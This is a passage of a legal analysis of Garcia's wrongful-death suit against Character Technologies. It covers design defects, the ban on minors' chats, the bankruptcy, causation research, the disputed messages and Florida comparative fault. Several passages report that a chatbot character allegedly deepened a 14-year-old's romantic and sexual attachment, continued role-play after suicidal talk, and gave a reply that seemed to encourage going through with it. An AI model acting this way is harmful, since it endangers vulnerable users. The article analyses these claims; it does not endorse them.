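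Goldman worried more about companies that let other developers build on their models. If a supplier is strictly liable for whatever those developers make, it may refuse to let them use its models, which would leave fewer companies offering chatbots and fewer kinds of chatbot. Conway's ruling does not go that far, because she relied on Google's alleged involvement in this particular app. But the defect she identified in Google's component was its human-like quality, which nearly every conversational model has. A supplier that closely adapts its model to a customer's app would have reason to worry, and might insist on age checks or other safeguards in its contracts.

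### The case for a safer design

Garcia's lawyers included Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center. They responded to the argument that liability would chill speech by saying that the suit targeted the app's design, and that safer designs were available. The company could have confirmed users' ages, let them exclude indecent content and made it easy to report a dangerous conversation. These features would not prevent an adult from writing a tragedy on the app.

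The reply is weaker where the safer design would change what characters say, as with Garcia's complaint that the chatbot never told Sewell it was not human. A character that keeps interrupting a story to say it is a computer program would spoil the story for many adults. The app could give the same information in a notice outside the conversation, which would disrupt the story less.

Character Technologies announced child-safety measures and suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, which suggests that such features were feasible. Federal rules of evidence would have limited how she could use the announcement. A plaintiff cannot use later safety improvements to prove that a product was defective, since companies might then avoid making them, but she can use them to show that a precaution was possible if the defendant disputes it. Florida does not require proof of a safer alternative,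 as its Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), but such proof strengthens a claim.

### What the company did about minors

On 29 October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. It would limit their time in these chats until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The company acted after several lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers, so fear of damages was at most one of its reasons.

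Teenagers' loss of open-ended chats is the clearest example of lost speech in the case. Many of them must have used the app for harmless stories or jokes, which ended along with the dangerous conversations. That fits the critics' prediction that a company will restrict far more than it needs to. But adults, whom the chilling-effect argument is mainly meant to protect, kept their open-ended chats.

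Others thought the company had done too little. The Kentucky Attorney General objected in a complaint that the company had removed only one feature for minors and had introduced another, Stories, that let them set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters. Garcia wanted proof that the company could verify ages effectively, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025). If it cannot, teenagers can get around the ban by lying about their age, and adults may still have to hand over personal information to keep using the app.

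### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company's finances do not support the conclusion that litigation destroyed a speech platform, though a critic of Garcia's suit might draw it.

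According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Character.AI said that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration to the court, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

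The app may well survive. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for it with a bid of more than $32 million and intends to keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and is due to consider it on 7 and 8 December 2026.

### A jury considers design

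No jury heard Garcia's design claims, but one in Los Angeles considered similar claims about social media in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., alleged that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, which had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, which owns Instagram, and 30 per cent to YouTube.

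The trial shows that a court can at least try to separate design from content. Jurors were told to ignore what was in the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen, because Section 230, a federal law, shields companies from liability for what their users post. It is less clear whether people can judge an endless feed without thinking about what fills it. In Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta makes a version of Goldman's point, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform. In June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta and Google have both appealed.

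A second Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, was about to begin in November 2026 when Snap settled. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* that experts think technology companies dislike their chances with juries. Settling spares the companies that risk but delays any clear rule about which features are defective, and this uncertainty leads cautious companies to restrict too much.

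K.G.M.'s victory only partly supports Garcia's argument. The jury decided a negligence claim, so it did not have to find that an app is a product. An endless feed also works the same way whatever it contains, whereas a chatbot's human manner exists largely in its words. However, Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people write, and Character Technologies' own model wrote the Daenerys messages. Even if Meta wins its appeal under that law, a chatbot maker may be unable to use the same defence.

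## Did the chatbot cause the death, and what responsibility falls on the parents?

Even if Garcia proved that the app was defective and the company careless, she still had to show that these faults caused her son Sewell's death. That raises three questions: whether chatbots of this kind can drive a young person to suicide at all, whether Sewell's death would have happened without this one (but-for causation), and whether its role was close and foreseeable enough for the law to impose liability (proximate causation). Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, so she never weighed evidence on these questions.

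### Research on young people and companion chatbots

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of these, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Attachment to a chatbot is evidently common, and it rarely ends in a death like Sewell's. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether AI companions make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek them out.

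*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may simply have chatted more. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, whereas Garcia told the Senate that Character.AI users reportedly average more than two hours.

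Neither study measured suicide, and even one that did would be weak evidence of what caused a single death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide over some period, compared with 15 in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users who are otherwise the same. The chatbot would then account for 5 of those 15 deaths, or one in three. Those figures alone would not be enough for a plaintiff, who must show that her explanation is more likely than not. If the rate among heavy users were 25 in every 100,000, the chatbot would account for 15 of the 25 deaths, or 60 per cent. Courts sometimes reason this way about drugs and chemicals. Without such figures, Garcia would have had to rely mainly on evidence about Sewell himself.

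Calvert (2024), in *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death*, suggested the defendants might point out that thousands of minors apparently used the app and only one had killed himself. He was discussing incitement, which requires that speech be likely to produce the act. The point is weaker as an argument about causation, because a medicine can cause one patient's death even if thousands of others take it safely. In September 2025, a Colorado family also sued the company over the death of their 13-year-old daughter.

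### Suicide usually has several causes

The technology blog Techdirt (2026) argued that lawsuits like Garcia's assume a far better understanding of suicide than anyone has. Clinicians often cannot predict it even in patients they are treating. Another Techdirt article, *Human Problems*, concluded that nobody can know for sure why Sewell died.

That is probably true, but a civil court does not require certainty. Florida juries can find that negligence was a legal cause of a death even if it combined with other causes, as long as it contributed substantially. Specialists can also reconstruct what led to a suicide, even one that nobody predicted, from medical records, messages and interviews, though hindsight and grief may affect what relatives remember.

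Miers (2026) wrote in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* that users in the current lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot. She cited Adam Raine, a California teenager who reportedly sought help before turning to ChatGPT. Garcia alleged that Sewell's warning signs appeared after he started using Character.AI in April 2023. In her account, he became withdrawn by May or June and saw a therapist five times that November and December.

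The therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and disruptive mood disorder about seven months after he joined the app. The diagnoses do not show that he was ill before he joined, and because many such conditions first appear in adolescence, they do not show that the app made him ill either. The therapist blamed social media without knowing about Character.AI, so that opinion does not help much in deciding whether his illness came before the app or because of it.

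### Two readings of the messages

In the last published exchange, Sewell offered to come home and the Daenerys character urged him to. Neither mentioned death, and out of context the exchange reads like a scene between separated lovers. Sewell wrote under invented names, and a notice in the app said that everything the characters said was made up. Garcia called the notice ineffective, according to Law360. An earlier exchange, which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduced in its order, also supports the reading that coming home did not mean dying. Sewell called his world cruel but promised to "keep living" while he tried to get back to Daenerys, so in that message returning to her was a reason to stay alive.

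Other messages suggest that "home" had come to mean something else. The Tech Justice Law Project says the chatbot repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions, an idea popular with some teenagers online that a person can move into a fictional world. In another published conversation, Sewell suggested he and the character might die together.

In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside said chatbots should have hard stops on language that romanticises suicide, and gave "going home" as an example. But she spoke a year after Garcia's suit had made the phrase notorious. In February 2024, a filter that checked only for dangerous words would have missed it. Detecting the danger would have required linking the phrase to what Sewell had said before.

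Garcia's evidence is stronger on those earlier conversations, although critics dispute that too. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* quotes the character telling Sewell "Don't even consider that!" Garcia's complaint cites a conversation in which the character asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed a doubt, it replied that this was not a reason "not to go through with it". In the ABA Journal's version, the reply begins with "Don't talk that way", which the complaint's summary leaves out.

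The full reply is muddled, and a jury could read it as a clumsy attempt to dissuade him. Even on that reading, the character continued the role-play when it should have sent him to someone who could help. The company added a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a crisis line, but, as Calvert noted, only after Sewell's death.

The sexual exchanges matter to causation because Garcia says they deepened her son's attachment. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News in October 2024 that the user had rewritten some of the characters' replies, including the most graphic ones. The app lets users edit replies and labels those replies as edited. Garcia acknowledged in her complaint that some of Sewell's chats carried this label, but said the originals could have been more or less harmful. She also said that the screenshots she used were unedited unless they showed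 the label. At trial, the company's records could have shown which replies he had edited and what they originally said.

### The messages that the public has not seen

In a brief of 8 September 2025, Garcia's lawyers cited a message that Sewell sent to the chatbot minutes before he died. They called it the most significant evidence so far and "powerful evidence of the causal link" between the app and his death. The public copy of the brief blacks out the message and what Shazeer said about it under oath.

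The company also withheld the message from Garcia by claiming it was a trade secret. She told the Senate this was "unconscionable" and asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A large collection of chat logs might qualify, since it could reveal how a model behaves, but a few sentences by a 14-year-old seem unlikely to teach a competitor anything.

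The secrecy is a problem for critics who rely on the published exchange, because that exchange is incomplete, but Garcia's supporters also have to take her lawyers' word for what the missing message contains.

### Would Sewell have lived without the app?

Garcia's best evidence that Sewell would not have died but for the chatbot concerns the months before his death rather than the final minutes. She alleged that late nights on the app left him short of sleep, and that his school cited him six times for lateness. On 23 February 2024, the day his parents took his phone, he wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany" and would do anything to be with her again. Garcia learned after his death that he had then tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer.

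This is good evidence of dependence, but other things were going wrong in the same week. Sewell had got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, had told the teacher he wanted to be expelled, and had had his phone taken away. Garcia could answer that the phone mattered to him because he used it to talk to Daenerys, as the journal suggests. The timing of the last exchange doesn't show whether the character's reply prompted the death or Sewell had already decided to end his life and wanted to say goodbye.

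For the product-liability claims, Garcia had to show that particular design defects caused Sewell's death, not just that he would have lived if Character.AI had never existed, because Conway had excluded ideas and expressions from those claims. An age check that relied on a typed birthday might not have stopped him, since by Garcia's account he once used her computer to open a new account. An alert to his parents is more likely to have helped. They had already found him a therapist and taken away his phone, so they would very likely have acted if they had learned that he was talking about suicide.

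### Suicide as a superseding cause

A but-for cause may not be a proximate cause. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as one because the person chooses it. In Florida, an intervening act generally breaks the chain only if it was unforeseeable. Judge Conway discussed suicide when she decided whether the company owed a duty of care, but she did not rule on superseding cause.

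*Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016) would have helped Garcia. A patient killed herself after telling her doctor's office that she had stopped taking an antidepressant and felt unwell. The Florida Supreme Court held that the doctor had a duty to treat her with proper care and left it to a jury to decide whether her suicide was foreseeable. The defendants could have replied that an entertainment company, unlike a doctor, does not take responsibility for a person's health.

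Garcia would have pointed out that Sewell had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, so the warning was in the company's system even if no employee read it. There had also been a public warning in March 2023, weeks before Sewell joined Character.AI, when the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot on another company's app.

Conway ordered the defendants to answer the complaint by June 2025. In an answer, defendants must raise defences such as the fault of the victim or of other people. Published accounts of the case do not appear to report which defences these answers raised, so it is unclear whether the companies formally blamed Sewell or his parents.

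OpenAI's November 2025 answer in the Raine case is an example of how a chatbot maker can contest causation. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that Raine had misused it, that he had shown risk factors for years, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Character Technologies could have made some of these arguments, but Garcia said its chatbot never told Sewell to talk to a person who could help.

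### Would a warning have changed anything?

Garcia alleged that if she had known of the app's dangers, she would have kept Sewell off it and sought more help for him. De Freitas argued in his motion to dismiss that her complaint did not show she had restricted or monitored her son's access to technology, used parental controls, or routinely read the warnings that come with software.

He argued that a warning cannot prevent harm if the parent would have ignored it. Florida law partly supports this argument. Plaintiffs lose a failure-to-warn claim if they did not read the warning that came with the product, or if they already knew of the danger. But Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and she let the claim proceed without finding that a warning would have saved Sewell.

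Goldman asked whether Garcia had used the service herself and would have seen a warning there. If she hadn't, only Sewell would have seen a notice inside the app. His mother could have seen the app-store listing, but it rated the app as suitable for ages twelve and up. Garcia also says in her complaint that this rating got the app past certain parental controls. The controls De Freitas mentioned might therefore not have blocked the app even if a parent had used them.

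### What the parents knew and did

Garcia's main reply to criticism of her parenting is that she did not know what the app was. According to Tech Justice Law's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), she had never heard of Character.AI until a detective found it open on her son Sewell's phone after his death. She and Sewell's father had made him wait to use the internet and had warned him about strangers and bullying, but those warnings were about other people, not chatbots.

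According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell paid for his subscription from late 2023 with a cash card meant for school snacks. A parent who checked the card might have noticed the $9.99 charge, but it would not have revealed what the characters were writing. His therapist, who was looking for the cause of his troubles, did not find the app either, which also counts in the parents' favour.

The therapist had advised that Sewell use less social media, and taking away his phone was close to that advice, though the parents' decision is easy to criticise in hindsight. Garcia had hidden the phone because Sewell had found it before, and she thought he was coping well that weekend.

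Access to a firearm is the most serious point. Techdirt's *Human Problems* notes a strong association between guns in the home and higher youth suicide rates. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell found his stepfather's gun while looking for his phone, and police determined that it had been stored in line with Florida law. That law allows a gun to be kept in a locked box, with a trigger lock, or in any place a reasonable person would believe to be secure. A jury could still have found the storage careless, since obeying a safety statute does not rule out negligence. Such a finding would not have cleared the company, because a death can have more than one but-for cause.

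### How Florida divides the blame

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for a harm. Florida applies the rule to both negligence and product liability, and each defendant pays only its own share. Since March 2023, anyone more than 50 per cent responsible for their own harm receives no damages in most of these cases.

Jurors can also assign fault to people nobody has sued, if a defendant names them and proves they were at fault. In *Y.H. Investments v. Godales* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed this for a parent whom the injured child could not have sued. The defendants could have asked the jury to assign a share of the fault to Sewell's stepfather over the gun. They could also have asked it to assign a share to Sewell, whom it would have judged by what is reasonable for a child of his age and experience.

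Under Florida's wrongful-death statute, a parent's fault can reduce or bar that parent's own award, but it is not a defence against the other parent. This could have mattered because Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., joined the suit as a plaintiff in July 2025. A parent's fault does not count as the child's fault either, but it still lowers what the estate collects, because the company does not pay the share of the damages assigned to a parent.

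The estate's part of a wrongful-death award would have been small in any case, because for a child with no spouse or children it covers mainly medical and funeral costs. Most of the money would have compensated the parents for their own suffering.

All figures in this example are invented. A jury values each parent's loss at $1 million and the estate's at $20,000. In one version, it assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the company, 20 per cent to one parent, 10 per cent to another adult in the home and 10 per cent to the child. In the other, it assigns them 30, 55, 5 and 10 per cent respectively.

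| Who recovers | Parent 20% at fault, company 60% | Parent 55% at fault, company 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parent at fault | $600,000 | Nothing |
| Other parent | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Estate | $12,000 | $6,000 |

The other parent might object that someone else's fault has cut their award from $1 million to $300,000, even though the rule treats survivors separately. The company would reply that it is raising no defence against that parent and is paying only its own share.
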